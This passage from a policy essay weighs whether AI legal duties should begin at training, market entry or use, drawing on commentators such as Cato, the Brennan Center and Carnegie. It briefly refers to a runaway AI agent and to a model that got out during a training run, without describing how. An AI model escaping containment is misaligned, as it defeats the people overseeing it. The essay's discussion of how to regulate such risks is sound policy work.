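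Others think Amodei would slow development too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argues for banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If these critics are right, notices and containment rules would slow development only a little but would be nowhere near sufficient.

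Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. This suggests that voters would accept some delay for the sake of safety. But the polling was about safety rules in general, so it is weak evidence of whether people would accept a particular delay, or a rule that begins at training rather than at release.

American law makes some early duties harder to impose than others. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports requiring approval for dangerous AI and classifying research, which restricts who may share it. It warns that an approval requirement would run into limits on how agencies make rules. Classification could count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A duty to secure a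 data center or stop a runaway AI agent restricts conduct more than speech, so it should be easier to defend.

The burden is therefore acceptable for light duties and for security measures that a careful company would take anyway. Whether it is acceptable for a power to halt training depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which can't be determined from the incidents of 2026.

### The case for waiting until market entry

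A market-entry trigger is easy to observe and leaves research alone. It also gives certainty, because a company can tell what its duties are and when they begin, and an official can check without asking what staff were doing months earlier.

The Senate negotiators and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act chose release or supply to outsiders as the trigger for legal duties. Others share the values behind that choice without necessarily defending the trigger. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from the need for certainty, objecting that no clear thresholds show when a company has failed to meet its commitments and that the executive branch can punish a developer without much justification. It also warns that an administration could violate the First Amendment by using safety powers against a company whose models it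 considers politically biased.

This is a serious warning about early duties, because an official who can interrupt training has more influence over a company than one who can only inspect a finished product. But vague powers over release are dangerous too, and Cato's main examples concern restrictions that the government has already imposed or threatened without a specific statute. The remedy is to limit the official's discretion and tie the duty to an event with a clear date, such as the start of a training run above a fixed size or the first time a model is allowed to use an outside network.

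Visibility is a better argument for starting duties at market entry. Brinton values release partly because outsiders can then see what a model can do. But a law that applies only to what everyone can see will not cover anything a company keeps in-house. Requiring companies to give notice of large training runs would make part of that work visible, at least to the government.

Breakthrough Journal makes the argument from proportion, contending that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and that the plausible remedies are less sweeping than either side expects. This is a reason to reject a license for every training run, but it hardly counts against requiring a company to isolate a hacking test, which is very close to ordinary security practice.

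A duty that applies at release can also make a developer start complying early, but only for a model it hopes to sell. Market entry is a poor trigger for duties that protect bystanders during development, though it remains the better one for duties that protect customers, such as documentation and tests of the version on sale.

### Regulating use instead of development

Another group would regulate what people do with AI rather than its training or release. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argues that rules on applications focus on real harms and make those most responsible directly liable. It also defends open-source models, arguing that many people with different expertise can find and counter threats better than a few. A duty that begins at training would burden developers who want to share their work, perhaps long before anyone has misused it.

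Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) summarize the wider dispute between supporters of use-based and model-based rules. Supporters of use-based rules want to let developers experiment without licensing regimes and masses of technical standards. Supporters of model-based rules want developers to carry the regulatory burden so that everyone else can use AI freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that both approaches face serious objections, and that use-based regulation can be as onerous as model-based regulation, often more so. A rule on each application can affect thousands of schools, hospitals and small firms, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

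Use-based rules work well when the danger comes from the setting in which a model is used. A bank that rejects loan applicants unfairly should be held responsible, whoever trained the model. But in the Hugging Face case the developer was also the user, so the principle of holding the most responsible party liable would make OpenAI liable. None of the four incidents in the table involved an application such as lending or hiring, so a law organized around such fields would not have covered any of them.

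Governments can regulate every stage at once. Lawfare cites aviation, where authorities approve a new airplane before it flies, and separate rules cover pilots, maintenance, passengers and where planes can land. The comparison is useful, but approval before first flight is a much heavier duty than most early proposals for AI would impose.

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published on October 5 by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) says that safeguards must address risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Brennan Center thus treats a developer as one of the users whose conduct matters. A law written this way could cover Model B from the time its work became risky, even if the company never sold it. It would cover the September training run only if it defined use to include training, since nobody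 was relying on that model for anything when it got out.
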